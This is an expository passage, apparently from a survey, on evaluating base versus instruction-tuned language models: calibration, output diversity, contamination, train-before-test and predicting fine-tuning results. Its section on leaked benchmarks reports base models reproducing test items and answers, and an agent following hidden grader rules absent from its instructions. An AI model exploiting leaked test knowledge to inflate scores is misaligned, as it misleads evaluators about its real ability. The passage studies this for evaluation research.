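A base model with solved examples in its prompt can often do what a tuned model does from an instruction alone. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) studied how closely the two match in performance. They tuned Llama 2 and Mistral base models themselves on 37 language tasks rewritten as instructions, rather than using released chat models. They then gave the tuned models each test question without examples, and the base models the same question after several solved ones.

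The tuned models' performance correlated significantly with the base models' across tasks. The tuned models did best on tasks related to their tuning data. On the tasks furthest from that data, the two kinds of model performed most alike, and the tuned models solved none that the base models could not solve from examples. Both did worse when the prompts used harder wording, were translated into Scottish Gaelic, or had informative labels such as "Premise" replaced with "Input 1".

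Another of their experiments helps explain the match. They tuned a model to write its own examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model could use them even on tasks absent from the tuning data. The tuned model had evidently identified the kind of task from an instruction, while a base model normally needs examples to do so.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that both versions draw on what the model learned in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly makes it easier to use. This fits the Olmo result, in which the base model could already solve nearly every GSM8K problem within 16 attempts. The correlation between the two versions' scores doesn't prove this conclusion, because some tasks are easier than others for almost any model, which would also produce a correlation. The finding that the tuned models solved no additional tasks is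 stronger evidence, though it covers only a few tasks. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how far reinforcement learning can improve larger models.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 60 right (75 percent). It gives another 20 with 50 percent confidence and gets 10 right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 =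 0.12.

Evaluators need to report accuracy alongside calibration error, because a model can have low calibration error without knowing the answers. For example, a model that assigns 25 percent to every option in a four-choice question is perfectly calibrated but does no better than guessing.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an early and much-cited comparison. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that comparison as evidence that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI never released GPT-4's base model.

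Newer work on open models separates the effect of tuning from that of the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave MMLU questions to six pairs and read the models' confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each tuned model twice, first with the plain prompt they used for the base model and then with its chat template:

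| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
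| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027, so most of the increase in ECE comes from the change in weights. Tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 58 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would get by being almost certain of every answer. In each family the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one.

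Instruction tuning worsens calibration more reliably than it improves accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After tuning, accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply for all seven. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 percent, and its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

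The training objectives suggest why. Suppose that answer A is right in 70 percent of similar cases and B in the rest. A model in pretraining minimises its perplexity by giving A a probability of 70 percent. If training instead rewards each correct answer, the model maximises its reward by always choosing A, which pushes A's probability towards 100 percent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage models to guess.

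Base models are not well calibrated in every format, though. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base Gemma 3 27B to state its confidence as a percentage, instead of reading it from the probabilities of the answer letters, its calibration error was 0.52. The tuned versions had higher errors than their base models in all six pairs and under all three ways of asking for confidence. Tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own reply than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the question was asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

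Another possible fix is to use the base model to estimate how likely the tuned model's answer is. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried this with five Qwen3 models, and it worked poorly compared with checking how often the tuned model's own samples agree. A base model's good calibration on multiple-choice letters evidently does not extend to scoring another model's long answers.

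Tuning can also make a model's confidence depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrases of the same questions, and the chat model's answers varied more across paraphrases. Averaging over paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on individual paraphrases.

### Diversity of answers

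Training that concentrates probability on one answer also reduces the variety of what a model writes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning in the Olmo 3 experiments, across 15 tasks. The Think model kept 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct model kept 34 percent. Nearly all of Think's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, on data written by only two other models, while Instruct also lost a good deal during preference training. The RL-Zero models, which skip both stages, kept 93 percent on average. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

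Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, because varied mistakes also make a model look diverse. The Olmo study therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. The share of the drop that remained was 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for the short programs in MBPP, and under 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test. In creative writing, a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, even though the tuned models' stories were far more similar to one another.

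The loss of variety among answers matters for anyone who samples repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93 percent of the time, and its answers were too similar for a vote to correct many of the remaining errors.

It matters even more when researchers want to measure the spread of answers, as when they use a model to simulate survey respondents. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. They collected 200 answers and measured the total variation distance from the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A model that always answers A is 0.30 away from the 70/30 target.

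The average distance over five such targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 after tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after RLVR. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base further pretrained on code, did slightly better than that base, so the increase is not an effect of further training in general.

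However, a tuned model can do well on the same targets when the question is asked differently. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o sample one answer at a time, it was 0.52 away from the target on average. When they asked it to write out the probabilities in a single reply, the distance was 0.03. Plečko and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on real statistics. On their simpler tasks, the best model scored 22 when they read its estimate from the probabilities of the answers, and 41 when they asked it to choose a percentage range.

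The same change of format helps with surveys. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions. When they asked it to play 100 different people and pooled the answers, the predictions were a distance of 0.46 from the real results. The distance fell to 0.22 when they instead asked it once per question for the distribution of answers.

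## Does a higher score show more ability or more practice at the test?

One model can outscore another because it is more capable or because its training gave it more practice at the test. Comparing only base models doesn't separate the two causes, because developers now also include instructions and worked answers in the training that produces base models, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

Training on the test data means that the training set includes the benchmark's own questions and answers. This breaks a basic rule of machine learning, even if the developer did it by accident, such as by collecting a web page that lists the questions. Training on the test *task* means training on material of the same kind, such as other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. This is allowed and may well produce a more useful model, but it makes scores hard to compare when one developer has done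 much more of it than another.

### Training on the test's own questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks for test data in four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, switched off every stopping rule, and let it write until it reached the length limit. A base model would normally invent more questions in the same style. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test set that were not in the input, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through the programming test HumanEval in order and reproduced a misspelling of "example".

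A test item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
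| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. However, the final column does not rank models by ability, because leaked questions count as wrong even if a model could have solved them unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7, which is surely far below what it could score on new problems of the same difficulty.

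The leak rates may be too low or too high. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough checks, yet only 6.1 percent of its items counted as leaked from ERNIE, presumably because the HumanEval+ reference solutions are worded differently. All four models had leak rates of 13 to 14 percent on WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model can produce a match there by altering the sentence it has just read, so the paper does not treat those matches as signs of a leak.

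Evidence of leaks in post-training is less direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks to complete on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions never mentioned them. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included at least one rule that was in the hidden tests but not in the instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

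A model might guess some of these rules, such as vocal ranges, which any harmony textbook gives, and a more capable model would guess more. The results also depend on the judging of another language model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a result that guessing explains poorly. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule.

A developer can also tune a model closely to a benchmark without using its test items. The same paper reports results for two agents on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, but one would also expect a drop from models with a lot of practice at the originals.

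### Practice at the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice contributes to scores. They regard this practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers can do it openly by adding instruction data to pretraining, as those of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 reported doing. They can also do it indirectly. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produced, which favours data that resembles the benchmarks.

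Technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They tested them all on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
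- C is its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- c_e is the value of log C at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the max term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C above c_e.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
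- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

Suppose that logarithms are to base 10, α is 0.2, c_e is 22 and θ is 0.07. An older model pretrained with 10²³ operations would score 0.2 × (23 − 22) + 0.25, or 45 percent, and a newer model with the same compute would score 52 percent. The older model would need more than twice the compute to match it. The value of θ is close to the real result for MMLU, and the others are invented.

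At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points. After fine-tuning, no significant gap remained on either test.

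The finding of no significant gap is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related regression, the remaining gap on MMLU was −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K it was 0.0, with a standard error of 3.2, so either group could still lead by about six points, though that is much less than 19.

The method also assumes that the models were fine-tuned enough for further practice to make little difference. Otherwise the newer models, which had practised before, would still be better prepared. The older models caught up, which suggests that the fine-tuning was enough. Poorly chosen settings for the newer models could also have produced this result. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison, giving each newer model the best of five learning rates and keeping the older models' original settings. The gap moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

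They next tried to create the gap themselves. They took older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data, leaving another copy unchanged. The fine-tuned copies outscored the unchanged ones by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. This makes sense if every fine-tuned copy had practised but only some of the newer models had. The lead disappeared after they fine-tuned both sets of copies on the task.

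In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effect of practice at a format from that of leaked questions. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in their original cloze format, which scores the probability of each full answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models gained a lead about as large as their lead on MMLU. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice data removed the lead, even though that data was intended for MMLU. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when it became a cloze test, so they were better at choosing letters but did not necessarily know more.

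GSM8K has no lettered options, so this experiment does not rule out leaked GSM8K questions. Almost all 56 models came out after GSM8K, so most of the older ones could also have seen its questions. But copies of a benchmark accumulate on the web over time, so newer models may have seen more of them.

The correction also works less well on some harder tests. Newer models led on all five that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried, and the same fine-tuning reduced every lead. It left no significant gap on three, but it removed only 19 percent of the lead on MMLU-Pro and 33 percent on the hardest problems in MATH. One possible reason for the MMLU-Pro result is that its questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. These results also don't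 rule out that newer models are slightly better at difficult material.

Giving every model the same practice changed their ranking as well as their scores. Among the 56 models, the average one moved 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every model in Pythia, an older family trained on curated text, scored no better than chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same trend with compute. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute was also only about a sixth as large as it had appeared before fine-tuning.

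Whether this practice should count as ability depends on the task. Skill at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer has little use outside exams. But models also learn mathematics by solving many problems, so it would be wrong to dismiss the 19-point lead on GSM8K as mere familiarity with the test. Still, the lead took little training. Each model went through about 200 million tokens of mathematics data three times, which for Llama 2 adds up to about 0.03 percent of the 2 trillion tokens in its pretraining.

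Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) turned this correction into a general way of comparing models. They give every model the same task-specific training before testing it, whereas direct evaluation tests each model as released. They call their method train-before-test and use the term *model potential* for what it measures, which is how well a model performs after a fixed amount of preparation.

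They applied it to 61 models from six families, both base and instruction-tuned, on 24 benchmarks. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples, and they used up to 50,000. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. For each pairing, they tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

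Zhang and colleagues then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 with train-before-test. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put an average of 76 percent of model pairs in the same order under direct evaluation and 88 percent with train-before-test. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of only 0.55 under direct evaluation, compared with 0.84 with train-before-test.

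Some of the disagreement under direct evaluation is noise, since models with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically indistinguishable scores as ties, the averages became 0.58 and 0.77, so noise explains only a small part of the improvement.

They also put the scores into a table of 61 models by 24 benchmarks and applied principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, and the analysis measures how much of the total variation it accounts for. If it accounted for all of it, one number per model would be enough to work out the model's score on any of the benchmarks. The first component accounted for 70 percent of the variation under direct evaluation and 86 percent with train-before-test. A model's score on this component also rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and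 colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates model potential, and that the other differences under direct evaluation may come from different amounts of practice at particular tasks.

The mix of models probably makes that single factor look stronger. The largest has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and Qwen2.5 14B will score higher than the smallest GPT-2 on almost any test. The range of sizes can't explain the improvement from one method to the other, because both used the same models. But someone choosing between three models of similar size should expect benchmarks to agree less often than these averages suggest.

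Zhang and colleagues included no model with more than 14 billion parameters, because of the cost. Most of their benchmarks are older multiple-choice tests, and only GSM8K and NQ-Open require the model to write an answer. They also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so the method tends to work on those that remain. The results therefore provide little evidence about large models working as agents, or about tasks that a model can't learn from a few thousand examples.

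In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) add that the agreement is still imperfect. They suggest that LoRA may not fully adapt the models, or that some of the remaining disagreement is measurement noise. The rankings may also differ because the models have different strengths, which would be harder to reconcile with the single-factor account.

Some researchers object that disagreement between benchmarks is useful. If one model is better at mathematics and another at answering medical questions, a ranking that hides this is less helpful to people choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues reply that benchmarks for the same skill also disagree, that no benchmark matches a real application exactly, and that users often adapt models anyway. These are good reasons to prefer train-before-test for someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but they are less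 convincing for someone who will use it as released, because differences in preparation affect the answers that person gets. If one developer has spent heavily on medical training data, a customer who can't or won't repeat that work benefits from the resulting advantage, but train-before-test may remove it from the comparison.

Train-before-test measures versions that the evaluator made for the test, not the released product. Zhang and colleagues say that direct evaluation is still the way to judge whether a model is ready to deploy, and they recommend reporting both. Their method is most useful for choosing a model to adapt or deciding which unfinished checkpoint to develop further. In either case, the model that scores higher under direct evaluation may score lower after fine-tuning, as model Q did in the invented example.

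It is also hard to apply to closed models, because many commercial providers do not easily allow customers to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers, but evaluators still can't run the test. Optimizing the prompt separately for each model is a weaker form of preparation that works without access to the weights. Even with open models, fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune their models and about 400 to evaluate them. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save some of this compute by running fewer benchmarks, since the ranking of models on one benchmark predicts their ranking on others fairly well.

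### Preparing a model without a training set

Many newer benchmarks come with no training data, and the dataset used as a substitute can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on Math-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Choosing one of them may favour whichever model happens to suit it.

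Their alternative, published in March 2026, prepares each model by reinforcement learning in two stages. It needs very few labelled examples.

1. The model repeatedly answers a single question whose correct answer is known. Training rewards correct answers in the required form, which teaches the model what the task looks like.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions, without access to the correct answers. It produces 32 answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most common one. If 20 of the 32 answers are "12", for example, those 20 get the reward, whether or not 12 is right.

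The second stage works only if the most common answer is right often enough, which is why the first stage matters. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, the model learned to give consistent answers by answering "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses. Its accuracy, averaged over the four diagnoses, was 25 percent.

The method trains a model on a benchmark's questions but never uses their answers. The model could still adapt to those particular questions instead of the task. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of Math-500 and found that they scored almost the same on both halves. The Math-500 score also changed by less than one point across three random choices of the single labelled example.

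Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and kept its lead. Such training may therefore give a model something that this preparation does not.

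The published scores came from the original papers rather than new runs, so the two comparisons differ in more than the preparation. The effect of this is visible in a second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and a version tuned with a method called Oat-Zero:

| Test | Base, published | Tuned, published | Base, prepared | Tuned, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
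| OlympiadBench | 0.1 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 12.5 |

The tuned model scores lower after preparation than in the original paper. Preparation may have harmed it slightly, but the drop could also come from differences in prompts, sampling or length limits. Those differences are very unlikely to explain most of the base model's 40-point rise. The base model's published score of 0.6 percent is therefore apparently almost no guide to the mathematics it can learn to do with a little preparation.

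Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but their results show only that the gains are easy to obtain. They close most of the gap between the base model and the tuned versions by giving the base model a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the tuned versions. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the format and how much from better reasoning.

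On the clinical benchmark, a model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and names the diagnosis. No training set exists, and doctors would have to label cases to make one. Wang and Heckel used one labelled case for each of the four diagnoses and prepared the models on the remaining cases. Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9 to 42.3 percent, and MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma for medicine, rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did about as well as the doctors in an earlier study.

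This is good evidence that direct evaluation underestimated the models, but weaker evidence that they can do a doctor's job, because they practised on the test cases themselves and received all the information at once. Wang and Heckel did not use the version of the benchmark in which the model must decide which examinations and tests to request, as a doctor would.

Preparing and testing a small model on GSM8K took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Majority voting doesn't suit programming because two correct programs can be written quite differently and so wouldn't count as agreeing. Wang and Heckel also haven't extended the method to agents.

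### Abilities that seem to appear only at scale

Practice at the test also affects forecasts of what larger models will be able to do. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent" abilities. On tests of these abilities, small models scored at chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. This was worrying because a dangerous ability might also appear without any sign of it in smaller models.

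Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the improvement begin in weaker models. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured each checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity on pretraining text, so lower is better. They then described scores on a task with a simple curve:

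score = a·max(E − L, 0) + b

Here L is the model's loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a is how fast the score rises once the loss falls below E, the point of emergence. Fine-tuning raised E, and more fine-tuning data raised it further, so models with a higher loss began to succeed. Snell and colleagues modelled this with a second equation, E = k·(log D)^γ + E₀, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, γ and E₀ are constants fitted to the results.

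The second equation can be used to forecast emergence. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, on different amounts of data. They then extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and used the larger models to check where emergence occurred. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict emergence from models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show it. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, they needed models with about half the compute. They also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at around 325 billion parameters, but no such model existed to test this.

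Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same shift in their older models. Without fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Accuracy also followed compute more closely after the practice, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute explaining 95 percent of the variation in scores, up from 63 percent.

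An earlier explanation for emergence was that accuracy gives no credit for partial progress. If so, the jump should disappear with a smoother measure, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on MMLU, and the jump remained. Performance rose more smoothly when they scored MMLU as a cloze test, even when they measured accuracy. Much of what seemed to emerge on MMLU was therefore the ability to answer with letters, while knowledge of the subjects had been growing more steadily.

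Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the small model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. The cloze results favour the first explanation for MMLU. GSM8K has no comparable check, and a small model trained on thousands of worked solutions may have learned some of its arithmetic from them.

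## Can tests of a base model predict how well its fine-tuned versions will do?

Train-before-test shows which model is best after fine-tuning, but it requires fine-tuning every candidate. Predicting the best model from tests of the base models would take much less compute. This works fairly well when the candidates differ a lot in size. But developers who compare training recipes or unfinished checkpoints usually have candidates of the same size, and some standard tests predict worse than guessing in these cases. The best predictor also depends on what the developer plans to do with the model next.

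### Image models

Researchers had already faced this problem with image models. They pretrain a model to classify a very large set of images and then adapt it to smaller tasks. They call its accuracy on the pretraining task upstream accuracy and its accuracy on the smaller tasks downstream accuracy.

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, gathered results from more than 4,800 experiments on models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. As upstream accuracy (on the pretraining task) rose, downstream accuracy (on the task the model was adapted to) usually levelled off well below 100 percent. The ceiling depended on which of two image sets was used for pretraining, so the difficulty of the downstream task can't be the only cause. Sometimes the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. For example, a stronger penalty on large weights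 in the model's last layer lowered upstream accuracy and raised downstream accuracy. Adaptation replaces that layer, and the penalty pushed useful information into the layers that remain.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt fine-tuned 19 models pretrained on ImageNet, computer vision's main benchmark, for six practical tasks. Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the tasks, including grading eye scans and identifying diseased cassava leaves. The gains were larger on photographs from wildlife cameras (1.1 points) and images of proteins in cells (2.9 points).

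More training data and more varied copies of the images still improved the eye-scan models, so they had not reached the limit of the task. Earlier research had found steady gains from better ImageNet models, but its datasets came from the web, as ImageNet's images did. An upstream score therefore seems to predict performance best on tasks that resemble the upstream data.

### Perplexity across sizes and within one size

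For language models, the usual upstream measure is perplexity. Zhang and colleagues measured it for their 61 models on encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025, which were too new for any of the models to have seen in pretraining. They then compared the models' perplexity ranking before fine-tuning with their ranking on each of 24 benchmarks after fine-tuning. For base models the average Kendall's tau was 0.78, so the two rankings put about 89 percent of pairs of models in the same order. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores but worsen perplexity on ordinary text, which obscures the relationship between the two.

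Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, asked the same question about models of a single size and got a very different answer. They continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the mix of sources, and the filtering and labelling of the texts. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: common-sense questions, questions with retrieved documents to consult, and questions to answer from memory.

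Fifty variants make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. For each pair, Zeng and colleagues checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which variant would do better afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would score 50:

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
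| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot score, questions with documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot score, questions from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Classifier combining five measurements | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

A developer who chose the variant with lower perplexity would have been wrong more than 60 percent of the time. The perplexity in the second row instead measures how well a model restores short spans of text that the evaluator has hidden. The few-shot score on questions with documents was the best single predictor overall. But the few-shot score on questions answered from memory did worse than guessing even at predicting fine-tuned results on the same kind of question, so close resemblance to the final task is evidently not enough to make a test a good predictor.

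Zeng and colleagues built the classifier by training decision trees on pairs drawn from 60 percent of the variants. They tested it on pairs from the rest and averaged the results over 20 random splits. On the test pairs, the best single measurement was right 68 to 72 percent of the time. Combining measurements in the classifier helped somewhat, but it was still wrong about 25 percent of the time.

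Many of those errors would matter little to a developer. The classifier did little better than guessing on the fifth of pairs whose fine-tuned scores were closest, but it was right about 90 percent of the time on the fifth with the largest gaps. When Zeng and colleagues used it to rank the variants, the best one was always among the top seven or eight. Each test group presumably had 20 variants, so a developer would still have to fine-tune more than a third of them to be sure of finding the best.

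The range of model sizes explains much of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' models vary so much in size that most pairs are easy to rank by either perplexity or benchmark scores. Tau can therefore be high even if either measure misranks the remaining pairs. Suppose ten models come in five sizes, with two models of each size, which makes 45 pairs. If perplexity gives the right order for all 40 pairs of different sizes and the wrong order for all 5 pairs of the same size, tau is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78, the same as the real average.

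Perplexity probably did worse than guessing because the variants had different training objectives. A narrow range of sizes can make perplexity uninformative, but it doesn't explain results worse than guessing. Some of the 50 variants were trained only to predict the next token, while others were trained to restore hidden stretches of text, or on a mixture of the two. Ordinary perplexity favours the variants with the most practice at next-token prediction, but the others apparently often did better after fine-tuning. Perplexity also did worse as the gap between two variants grew, which suggests a consistent bias rather than noise. This is another case where some models have had more practice at the test than others. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that models with incompatible objectives can't be compared on a common scale.

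All the models in the 61-model study are trained to predict the next token, as most current language models are. A developer whose variants are all trained this way should therefore see fewer reversals than Zeng and colleagues did, but can't assume the close agreement that Zhang and colleagues found across sizes.

### Open-ended answers and coding agents

Few-shot scores are a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned model will write long answers or work as an agent, because most base models can't yet do either. Researchers have instead tested whether a base model can recognise good work before it can produce it.

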